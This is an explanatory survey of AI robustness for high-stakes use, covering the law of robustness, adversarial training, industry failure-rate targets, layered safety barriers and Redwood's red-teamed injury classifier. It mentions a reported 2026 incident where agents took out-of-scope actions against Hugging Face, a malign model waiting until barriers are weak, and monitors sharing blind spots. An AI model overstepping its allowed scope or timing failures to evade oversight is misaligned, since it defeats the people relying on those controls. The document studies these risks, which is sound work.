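Fitting $n$ examples generally takes only about $n$ parameters. With that few, the Lipschitz constant must be of order $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in each input. For a small color picture with 3,072 values, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. Reducing the constant to order 1 takes about $nd$ parameters, or 3,072 times as many for pictures of that size.

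The proof adds up probabilities over all candidate models, as Alquier's simple generalization bound does. It relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a smooth function take nearly the same value on almost all inputs. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore can't be close to +1 on many inputs and close to −1 on many others, so one of the two values must have a probability below about $e^{-d/L^2}$. If the labels are random, +1 or −1, fitting all $n$ of them requires the function to take its rare value many times, and the chance of that is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. With $N$ candidate functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most $N e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $p$ parameters behaves roughly like $e^p$ separate functions, so a fit is very unlikely unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Solving for $L$ gives the law. Real labels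 aren't entirely random, but a model whose error is below the noise level has fitted some of the randomness in them.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with real image data in what they call a highly speculative discussion. Pictures vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so $d$ should be a smaller "effective dimension". For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, they assume this is a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 numbers in each picture. A robust model would then need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks trained for robustness on ImageNet had 0.1 to 1 billion. They suggest that perhaps robust ImageNet models didn't exist simply because nobody had built one large enough.

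The estimated model size depends heavily on the data's effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40 dimensions for ImageNet, which would reduce the requirement to about 560 million parameters. Networks of that size already existed and were not robust, so if 40 is right, they lacked something other than size. But 40 may be too low for this purpose, because data confined to a small region can behave as though they had more dimensions. Still, the range of estimates is too wide for a developer to use the law to decide how large a model to build.

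The law makes size necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Bubeck and Sellke show that for suitable data a smooth function with about $nd$ parameters exists, but the theorem doesn't imply that training will find it. The law also concerns the fit to the training examples, and they describe its connection with robust accuracy on new inputs as an open problem. Stopping training once the error reaches the noise level might avoid the need for a large model. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that others have since extended the law to common classification losses, but *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that for general data distributions, a number of parameters proportional to $n$ instead of $nd$ may be enough.

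In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern (2024) takes the law much further. Gwern pictures current networks as approximating curved boundaries with too few flat pieces, so adversarial training keeps failing because it repairs a few weak spots and leaves countless others. Bubeck and Sellke's proof doesn't rely on this picture. Gwern suggests that a language model on the scale of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, might need 100 trillion to be robust. Although Gwern is one of the most enthusiastic believers in scale, he doesn't expect the usual way of scaling to be enough, because training a model that large would take far more data than plausibly exists. He therefore proposes training enormous models on small, varied datasets, with unusually large training steps that might move them from memorized solutions to ones that generalize as people do. He argues that such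 models would be immune to adversarial attacks and provide "a sturdy foundation for AI safety", but rates the proposal as unlikely to be right.

### Errors under noise and the nearest error

A second line of theory connects average-case performance to worst-case performance. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples need no special explanation, because they follow from the ordinary errors classifiers make on images with random noise.

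Suppose that a classifier labels a picture correctly and that a flat boundary separates the picture from the region where the classifier is wrong. Add Gaussian noise of size $s$, so that each of the picture's numbers changes by an independent random amount with standard deviation $s$. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation $s$, however many numbers the picture has. If the classifier is wrong on a share $m$ of noisy copies, the distance from the original picture to the nearest error is therefore

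$$\text{distance} = s \cdot \Phi^{-1}(1-m)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-m)$ is the normal quantile, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $m$. The total length of the noise does grow with the number of dimensions. For a picture made up of 3,072 numbers, it is typically $s\sqrt{3072}$, or about $55s$.

| Error rate under noise | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise length divided by that distance |
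|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3*s* | 24 |
| One in a million | 4.8*s* | 12 |
| One in a billion | 6.0*s* | 9 |
| One in a trillion | 7.0*s* | 8 |

With $s = 0.1$, noisy copies typically lie 5.54 away from the original. A classifier that is right on 99% of them still has an error only 0.23 away from the original. Almost all random directions run nearly parallel to the boundary, so random noise can move an input a long way without crossing it, while an attacker can take the shortest path across.

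The formula supports the scale position in one respect, since a lower error rate always moves the nearest error further away, but the distance grows slowly. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a billion, a ten-million-fold improvement, increases the distance only 2.6 times. To push the nearest error out to $55s$, the error rate would have to fall to around $10^{-669}$. For small $m$ the distance grows roughly as $s\sqrt{2\ln(1/m)}$, so if the error rate falls as a power of computing power, the distance grows only as the square root of the logarithm of computing power. Lowering the average error rate therefore helps far more against accidents, where that rate is itself the risk, than against someone who searches for the error.

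Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that image classifiers roughly follow the formula. In one example, noise with $s = 0.08$ made a network mistake a panda for a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 away, and a search found one at 0.189. The search also found an error with a different wrong label only 0.024 away, so the formula can badly overstate the margin when applied to only one kind of error.

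The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality does not require a flat boundary, but it applies to the noisy copies instead of the original picture. Whatever the shape of the error region, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $s \cdot \Phi^{-1}(1-m)$ of an error, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $m$ is the error rate under noise. This distance is greatest when the boundary is flat. No architecture or training method can exceed this limit without lowering the error rate under noise, which is hard. When Ford and colleagues trained a network on noisy pictures, it reached 99.9% accuracy on the training set but only 77.5% on new pictures with the same noise.

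A network with near-perfect average accuracy may still fail on some inputs, even in a simpler problem. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Gilmer and others trained a network to tell points on one sphere from points on a larger sphere around it. The network made no errors on 10 million random points, but its boundary was in the wrong place along most axes. It therefore misclassified some ordinary points on the spheres that random sampling was very unlikely to hit.

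### Guarantees that nobody can write down

Believers in scale can also argue against the alternative, formal verification. The second lesson of Sutton's essay is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should build in only methods for discovering that complexity. Sutton is discussing knowledge of things like space and objects, but if people can't write down what an object is, they are unlikely to write the formal definition of catastrophe that a useful safety proof would need.

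The requirements researchers can write down tend to be stand-ins for real robustness, such as requiring that a classifier's answer stay the same when every pixel changes by less than some small amount. FAR.AI points out that real attackers have many other options, such as rotating a picture or choosing an awkward real photograph, and that protecting against one kind of change can weaken protection against another. Ford and colleagues measured such a tradeoff. On pictures with severely altered contrast, an ordinary classifier was right 85.7% of the time, but one trained to withstand small pixel changes was right only 55.3% of the time.

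The reply is that a specification can be useful without being complete. FAR.AI counts robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. By that standard, an attacker may trick a system into giving away 10% more in every trade, or even divert most of its resources for a while, as long as the damage isn't permanent and such tricks eventually run out. Some disasters are also easy to describe. A speed limiter would keep Christiano's self-driving car from racing through a residential area, without any definition of good driving. The limiter could even be a separate device that works however badly the learned model behaves, though it wouldn't protect a pedestrian from being hit at 20 miles an hour.

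A partial specification reduces risk more when failures are accidental than when an opponent causes them. If the written rules cover nine-tenths of the probability of catastrophe, the risk from accidents falls tenfold, but an opponent can concentrate on the remaining tenth. Pachocki's account of a 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, suggests that systems that pursue a goal hard may do much the same. The agents respected a boundary against manipulating people, but took other actions that were out of scope and violated the spirit of what they had learned in other settings.

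Scale changes how developers can specify what counts as a failure, but they still need to specify it. A learner can pick up from examples what nobody can define, but someone or something has to judge the examples. Pachocki describes the current method, in which a model usually scores behavior against a written specification or constitution, and training rewards whatever scores well. He calls this approach very effective in the average case but potentially brittle, because it depends on how many situations the oversight covers and how well the model generalizes beyond them.

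## The case for an acceptable failure rate instead of a guarantee

Scale may make failures much rarer, but it is unlikely to eliminate them. A safety engineer wouldn't call a system unsafe just because it can sometimes fail. The textbook chapter *Safety* describes the goal of safety engineering as an acceptably low level of risk, because few systems can guarantee that no accident will ever happen. Even a formal proof may rest on a wrong assumption about the environment. A safety engineer could therefore answer Christiano by replacing "never" with a limit on how much harm people will tolerate from the whole system, and designing the system to stay below that limit.

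Risk in this sense combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so the tolerated probability falls as the harm gets worse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. For risks in between, engineers commonly apply the ALARP principle, which requires operators to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

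### How industries set their targets

Civil aviation has the best-known target. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies failures of aircraft systems by severity. Under its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that causes passengers physical distress may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, and one that kills or seriously injures a few people about once in 10 million. A catastrophic failure, which kills several people and usually destroys the aircraft, may occur about once in a billion flight hours, a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour.

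The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that hazards in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of $10^{-7}$ per hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Checking every hazard against a shared limit was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 such failure conditions and allotted each an equal share, $10^{-9}$ per hour. The FAA has kept this rough figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, but it stresses that the figure is not a goal for the accident rate.

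In addition to limiting the probability of a catastrophe, the FAA requires that no single failure cause one. It makes only narrow exceptions, such as for a failure so physically implausible that nobody expects it ever to happen. In one of its worked examples, two failures have a combined probability of one in a billion, but the design still breaks the rules. One of the two is a hidden fault with a probability of four in 1,000, and the limit for such faults is one in 1,000. Aviation therefore combines a tolerated rate with something close to a worst-case requirement over the set of all single failures.

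Factories, railways and many other industries use IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns. Engineers estimate how often the equipment would cause an accident without protection and decide what rate they can tolerate. They divide the first rate by the second to find how much the protection must reduce the risk. Suppose that a chemical reactor would overheat dangerously once every ten years, and that its operator tolerates one explosion every 50,000 years. The shutdown system must then reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000, so it may fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed.

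Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, lists the standard's four safety integrity levels, and the University of Edinburgh's *ISO 61508 Development* (2024) gives the matching risk reductions:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if needed at most about once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often or continuously | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 10 to 100 |
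| 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The reactor's shutdown system needs level 3. Failure probabilities describe worn-out valves better than they describe software. Rausand distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic ones, which follow deterministically from a cause such as a design error and disappear only when the design, manufacturing process or operation changes. Software errors are systematic, so for software the level mainly determines which development techniques engineers must use. A neural network's errors are also systematic, because a network that gets an input wrong will get it wrong every time, apart from any randomness in how it picks its answers.

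Self-driving cars can also cause an accident while every part works as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, covers such hazards and singles out machine learning as a technique to which they apply. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sheet of ice on the roof of a truck. The car behind can't detect the truck's load properly, so it doesn't leave extra distance in case the ice falls.

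ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers try to shrink the set of scenarios that are both hazardous and unknown until the chance of meeting one is "sufficiently small". According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but does not provide the probabilities. Developers have to justify their own criterion. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the accepted rationales, including keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), being at least as good as the existing system or a competent human driver, and bringing a safety benefit that outweighs any new risks. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that the risk from unknown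 scenarios must also meet the criterion, and that manufacturers have to keep monitoring their vehicles after release.

German regulations accept compliance with the standard as a state-of-the-art safety assessment. But Putze and colleagues found that the standard never defines "hazardous behavior", a term its definitions of hazard and risk depend on. Its main objective, the absence of unreasonable risk, is therefore not clearly defined either.

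### A reliable part and a safe system

The failure rate of a component can differ greatly from the accident rate of the system around it. *Safety* gives safety engineer Nancy Leveson's example of a pressurized tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high can prevent the explosion even if the walls are thin. Conversely, parts that all work exactly as specified may still interact in a way that causes an accident.

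The chapter treats learned models as unreliable components and counts accuracy and robustness as forms of reliability. This shows a gap in Christiano's argument, because whether a bad output causes a catastrophe also depends on the parts of the system between the model and the world.

### A target for a chatbot

Suppose that a billion people each send a chatbot five queries a day, which makes about $1.8 \times 10^{12}$ queries a year. If society tolerates one catastrophe a century and nothing but the model prevents it, the permitted failure probability per query is

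$$\frac{1}{100 \times 1.825 \times 10^{12}} \approx 5.5 \times 10^{-15}$$

That is about one in 180 trillion, within the 10 to 30 nines that Christiano had in mind. Applying aviation's figure of $10^{-9}$ to each query would allow five catastrophes a day. Even at $5.5 \times 10^{-15}$, there is a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe within the century. Reducing that chance to 1% requires a rate about 100 times lower. If the developer then divides the allowed rate among 100 kinds of catastrophe, as the British regulators did for Concorde, the limit for each kind is about $5.5 \times 10^{-19}$.

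The target looks less extreme per hour than per query. One catastrophe a century is about one per 900,000 hours of operation. Under IEC 61508, a continuously operating safety system with that failure rate would only be at level 1, the lowest level. But the chatbot answers about 200 million queries an hour, and any of them could cause the catastrophe.

At such low rates, the difference between a tolerated rate and a worst-case requirement nearly disappears. Let $p(x)$ be the share of queries that consist of the input $x$, and $q(x)$ the chance that the model responds to it catastrophically. The failure probability is the sum of $p(x)\,q(x)$ over all inputs. To keep the sum below a target $\varepsilon$, every term must be below it, so for each input

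$$q(x) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{p(x)}$$

With $\varepsilon = 5.5 \times 10^{-15}$, a question that arrives 1,000 times a day may lead to catastrophe at most once in about 36 million answers. For a question that arrives once a year, the limit is 1%. An input that always causes a catastrophe is allowed only if it arrives no more than once a century, and a single such input can use up the entire allowance. The model must therefore be almost perfect on every input it is likely to receive, which is Christiano's requirement with a number in place of "plausibly".

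A tolerated failure rate still permits failures on inputs that nobody sends, but attackers can remove even this leeway by finding such inputs and sharing them, which makes them common. The calculation also doesn't suit a malign model that waits for an opportunity, because the same model may be answering all five billion queries a day and could fail on many of them at once.

For ordinary harms, such as a wrong date in an answer, the engineers' reply succeeds, and nobody needs a guarantee for every input.

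### Barriers that share the burden

The FAA's rule against single failures would forbid a design in which one bad output is enough for a catastrophe. *Safety* lists several ways to add protection, including human oversight, actions that people can undo, guardrails outside the model, and independent systems that detect mistakes and intervene. If the barriers are independent, their failure probabilities multiply. Take a model that fails on one query in a million, behind three barriers that each miss one failure in 1,000:

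$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-15}$$

The chatbot would cause about one catastrophe every 550 years, which is less than a fifth of the allowed rate, even though none of its four parts is extraordinarily reliable.

The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. Rausand counts a layer of protection as independent only if engineers can show that no common cause could make it and another layer fail together. The FAA warns that failures that look independent on paper may not be in practice, and has manufacturers look for shared causes. These include equipment installed too close together, outside events such as fires and bird strikes, and design or maintenance errors that affect several systems at once.

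A small overlap in what the barriers miss can undo most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose that when the first barrier misses a failure, there is a 1% chance that the other two miss it for the same reason. The combined rate is then at least $10^{-6} \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-11}$, so the chatbot causes at least about 18 catastrophes a year. A fourth barrier with the same weakness would barely lower that number.

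In AI systems, many things could cause several barriers to fail together. If a developer builds a chatbot and its monitor from the same base model, both may misread the same unusual input. Human reviewers are likely to make different mistakes, but if they see only what an automated monitor flags, they will miss whatever it misses. Attackers can keep trying until something gets past every barrier, and a malign model could wait until the barriers are weak. Barriers also help more with some outputs than with others. A bank can delay or reverse a transfer that an AI agent has ordered, but nobody can take back dangerous instructions that someone has already read.

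Barriers therefore raise the acceptable failure rate for the model itself, possibly by many orders of magnitude. But the developer has to show that the barriers rarely fail together, and demonstrating such a low rate is a separate problem.

### Acceptable risk in frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, rarely state what rate of harm they would tolerate. Ziosi and colleagues found that these developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must take certain measures. When a model reaches a threshold, Meta may withhold it or stop developing it, while Anthropic and OpenAI apply specific safety and security standards. A capability threshold reflects what harm a model could help to cause but not how likely that harm is, which also depends on who might misuse the model and what other protections exist.

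Many developers also rely on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds relative to some baseline. European transport regulation uses a similar principle, under which a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. But AI developers choose different baselines, such as human performance, the company's own previous model or a competitor's current one. If the baseline moves with each release, total risk can grow without any single step looking large. If ten successive models were each 20% riskier than the one before, the tenth would be about six times as risky as the original baseline.

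The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) requires acceptance criteria with a safety margin. The margin must allow for later improvements in a model's capabilities, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and people getting around its safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers' own frameworks often leave the margin out. The code permits purely qualitative estimates, such as "moderate" or "critical". Its example of a quantitative estimate multiplies a probability by an amount of damage in euros, but uses the letters X and Y instead of numbers.

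Frontier developers also tend to judge each risk separately, with little or no account of how the risks add up. The British aviation regulators started with a total acceptable risk and divided it into individual limits. Without a limit on the total, a model could pass every test and still carry more total risk than anyone would have accepted.

The numbers are missing because nobody has historical data on AI systems escaping human control, and because a precise figure based on guesses can hide how uncertain it is. Researchers have started to produce estimates for some risks. One group built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks by dividing each attack into steps, estimating how AI changes them and combining the results. Others propose that developers write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the probability of a catastrophe during a deployment stays below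 a stated threshold. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use safety cases for particular risks, but Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods as still at an early stage.

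## Adversarial training and certified bounds

Larger models and external barriers both leave the training objective unchanged. A middle position is that developers can keep using training, which is by far the best way known to build capable systems, if they rewrite the loss so that the worst cases dominate it. Christiano's procedure for hardening an agent already works this way.

The new loss is limited because it counts only the worst cases that someone can describe in advance or find during training. Some methods use the worst distribution near the training data, or the worst fraction of the sample. Adversarial training, the best-known method, searches for the worst version of each training example.

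### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \, \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes to an input. The expression in the middle is the adversarial risk from the first section. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the developer solves the outer minimization. The attacker moves second and knows all the parameters, so a model can't achieve low adversarial risk just by being unfamiliar to the attacker.

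The set $\Delta$ is the core of the threat model. In most research on images, an attacker can change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories, they set it to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A threat model can also limit what attackers know or how much they can compute, just as cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper has limited computing power.

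If a model's loss is small for every change in $\Delta$, no attack that stays inside $\Delta$ can succeed, even one that nobody has invented yet. This guarantee is much stronger than resistance to a list of known attacks, but it does not cover changes outside $\Delta$.

### One round of training

Finding the exact inner maximum is usually too hard, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent, a search that takes repeated small steps. One round goes as follows:

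1. Draw a small batch of training examples and move each one to a random point within the permitted changes.
2. Calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, and move every pixel a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the projection. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
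4. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered examples, using the original correct answers.

With $\alpha$ for the step size and $\Pi$ for the projection, steps 2 and 3 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \, \ell(f_\theta(x^t), y))\big)$$

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2. Seven steps could move a pixel with a value of 100 by up to 14, but the projection keeps it between 92 and 108. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary parameter update, so training takes roughly eight times the usual computation.

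Step 4 treats the altered examples as fixed, although the worst change depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut by showing that the effect of a small parameter change on the maximum can be calculated with the maximizing input held fixed. The theorem requires an exact maximum and a smooth function. Neither condition usually holds for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily. According to the tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, the procedure works better the closer the search gets to the true maximum.

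### A case that can be solved by hand

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula. The classifier multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. The margin $m = y(w \cdot x + b)$, where $y$ is the correct output, is positive when the classifier is right. The usual loss, $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, rises as the margin falls, so the attacker maximizes the loss by making the margin as small as possible.

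Changing one input value by $\delta_i$ changes the margin by $y\,w_i\,\delta_i$. The attacker can deal with each value separately and does best with $\delta_i = -\epsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, which lowers the margin by $\epsilon |w_i|$. Over all the values, the margin falls by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, written $\|w\|_1$:

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} \ell = \log\big(1 + e^{-(m - \epsilon \|w\|_1)}\big)$$

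Suppose a linear classifier with weights of 0.05 or −0.05 classifies a 784-pixel picture correctly with a margin of 2, and each pixel can change by at most $\epsilon = 0.1$. The absolute weights sum to 39.2, so the worst change lowers the margin by 3.92, to −1.92. The answer is then wrong, and the loss rises from 0.13 to 2.06. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the margin typically changes by only 0.14, so random testing would almost never reveal the problem.

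Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed this difference in practice. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong under the worst changes of up to 0.25 per pixel. A neural network had an 89.4% error rate against a simple one-step attack. Training it on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 90%, but training it against the attack reduced the rate to 17.9%. This is good evidence for the middle position, because training on an average over the permitted changes did almost nothing, while training on an approximate maximum over the same changes helped a great deal. However, the 17.9% applies to the kind of attack used in training, and when the improved network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

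### Failures that the search misses

Against stronger attacks, the networks Mądry and colleagues trained did better on handwritten digits than on CIFAR-10. On the digits, their network classified 98.8% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, and accuracy under attack was only 45.8%. A standard search could therefore still find a failure for more than half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures.

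Such figures can only overstate robustness, because a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the highest losses were all similar. They took this as evidence that much worse changes are hard to find with gradients, but acknowledged that isolated ones could exist. Gradients don't help find a failure that depends on a hash of the input, like the one in Redwood's thought experiment, because nothing about an input shows that it is close to one that triggers the failure.

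Training can also make the search less effective. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against a one-step search that allowed large changes, the networks learned to handle that search but had no resistance to the multi-step one. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a digit classifier against three types of change at once. Gradient-based tests suggested that it resisted all three, but its accuracy was only 52% against attacks that didn't use gradients. The training had hidden the gradients that the search follows without removing the failures.

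### Robustness to one kind of change

Protecting against one kind of change can weaken protection against another, as Ford and colleagues found with altered contrast. Tramèr and Boneh prove that two kinds of robustness can even be incompatible. In a version of their example, each input has one strong feature, which equals the right answer (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak ones. Each weak feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.03 toward the right answer. The sum of the weak features averages 300 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

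An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can move the sum by 600 and make it wrong 99.9% of the time, but can't flip the strong feature. An attacker who may make changes that add up to 2 can flip the strong feature but barely affects the sum. Relying on the strong feature therefore protects a classifier against many tiny changes, while relying on the sum protects it against a few large ones. Averaged over the two attackers, every classifier has an error rate of at least 50%, the rate it would get by always giving the same answer.

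The effect is less extreme on real images. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, training one model against several kinds of change usually raised the error rate by 5% to 10% over training against each kind alone. But they also show that combining a small rotation with pixel changes can do more damage than either alone.

Later work found similar limits. In experiments reported in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025), adversarially trained networks held up well against other attacks within the same threat model but poorly against changes of a different type. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that robustness carries over poorly even when only the size of the permitted change differs. Training on small changes didn't protect against large ones, and training on large changes reduced accuracy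 on unaltered and slightly altered pictures. A developer who doesn't know how large an attacker's changes will be therefore can't assume that training on large changes will also protect against small ones.

### How much data robustness takes

Adversarial training can also need far more examples than ordinary training. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for a classifier that has to tell which of two clouds a point in $d$ dimensions belongs to. The clouds' centers lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at a distance of $\sqrt{d}$, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation proportional to $d^{1/4}$. A single labeled point is enough to train a linear classifier that gets 99% of ordinary cases right, with the point itself as the weights.

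The formula for linear classifiers shows why this classifier isn't robust. Its typical margin is about $d$, but its weights consist mostly of noise, so their absolute values add up to about $d \cdot d^{1/4}$. An attacker can therefore lower the margin by about $\epsilon d^{5/4}$, which is more than $d$ unless $\epsilon$ is tiny. Averaging $n$ labeled points divides the noise in the weights by $\sqrt{n}$. To keep the attacker's effect below $d$, a developer needs

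$$n \gtrsim \epsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$$

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can reduce the extra data needed for robustness by more than a logarithmic factor. For a fixed $\epsilon$ and a million dimensions, robust learning needs on the order of 1,000 times as many examples as ordinary learning, ignoring constants. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a network fitted the training pictures almost perfectly even under attack, but its accuracy on new pictures was 47% under attack, compared with about 87% without an attack. The size of this gap depends on the data. On handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, the network reached about 90% accuracy under attack, with little difference between training and new pictures.

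More data may not be enough to produce a robust model if training has to pick a single model from a given family. The VC dimension of a family is the largest number of inputs that it can label in every possible way. If this dimension is finite, ordinary empirical risk minimization finds a good model given enough data. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, construct a family with a VC dimension of 1 for which the adversarial version fails, even though some model in the family is perfectly robust on the data they consider. For any method that picks one model from the family and any sample size, there is a data distribution on which the method has at least a one-in-seven chance of choosing a model with an adversarial error above 12.5%.

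In the core of the construction, each model fails at its own set of points near some of the inputs, and no two models share a failure point. Many models make no errors near the sampled inputs but fail near others, so a learner cannot use the sample to tell them apart from the robust model. A majority vote avoids this problem because at most one model is wrong at any point. Montasser and colleagues prove that combining models can achieve robustness for any family with a finite VC dimension, though their method may need a number of examples exponential in that dimension.

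*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) reduces the required number of examples to one proportional to the VC dimension. The method trains many models on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. For some families with a VC dimension of 20, it needs about two million models, and Montasser proves that fewer can fail however much data there is. Many natural families need far fewer. The theorem also assumes that every training run finds the true minimum of the adversarial loss on its sample, which projected gradient descent doesn't guarantee. Still, the theorem shows that part of the difficulty comes from requiring a single model and is avoidable in principle.

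### Redwood's injury filter

In a 2022 experiment at Redwood, Ziegler and colleagues placed no limit on how far an adversarial example could differ from the training data. The system received three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which no one got injured. A language model proposed sentences, and a classifier with 304 million parameters rejected any that it scored as too likely to contain an injury. The researchers trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labeled excerpts. They then ran three rounds of adversarial training, using failures that contractors wrote by hand, automatic paraphrases of those failures, and failures that contractors wrote with a software tool.

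The classifier rejected any sentence to which it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. This threshold also rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts, but human raters found the accepted sentences almost as good as unfiltered ones. On a test set of 100,033 ordinary excerpts, 2,447 of which contained injuries, the baseline classifier and the one that had gone through all three rounds of adversarial training each missed two. Most of the reliability therefore came from the strict threshold, before any adversarial training.

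This test was too small to rank the classifiers. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere between about 0.01% and 0.3%. Redwood therefore also measured how long contractors needed to find a failure:

| | Baseline classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The final classifier also caught most of the failures that contractors had found in earlier versions. Earlier versions missed most of the failures found in the final one, which suggests that these were old weaknesses that training hadn't removed rather than new ones it had introduced. Doubling the time contractors needed to find a failure is an improvement, but a tiny one compared with what high-stakes reliability requires. Going from 13 minutes to 1,000 hours would take about 12 doublings, and the experiment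 gives no reason to expect later doublings to be as easy as the first.

Redwood soon concluded that its initial announcement had been too positive. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, which Ziegler posted under his username, dmz (2022), reports that adversarial training had neither lowered the failure rate on random samples nor eliminated flagrant failures. A colleague took about 40 minutes to write an unmistakable description of a death that the final classifier rated as only 0.10% likely to contain an injury. Ziegler suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the contractors' examples, without becoming more reliable elsewhere.

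He doesn't think the experiment shows that adversarial training fails, either. The classifier was too small to learn the adversarial examples properly, the contractors mostly wrote borderline cases, and the team updated the model only once while collecting examples with the tool. The task was also a poor stand-in for the danger that worried Redwood. The classifier could fail by not understanding that a sentence described an injury, which Christiano calls a benign failure. Ziegler proposed tasks in which only a competent model could cause the catastrophe. Such a model should be able to avoid causing it easily if training gives it the right incentive. That is plausible, but the injury filter provides no evidence for it.

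### Language models under new attacks

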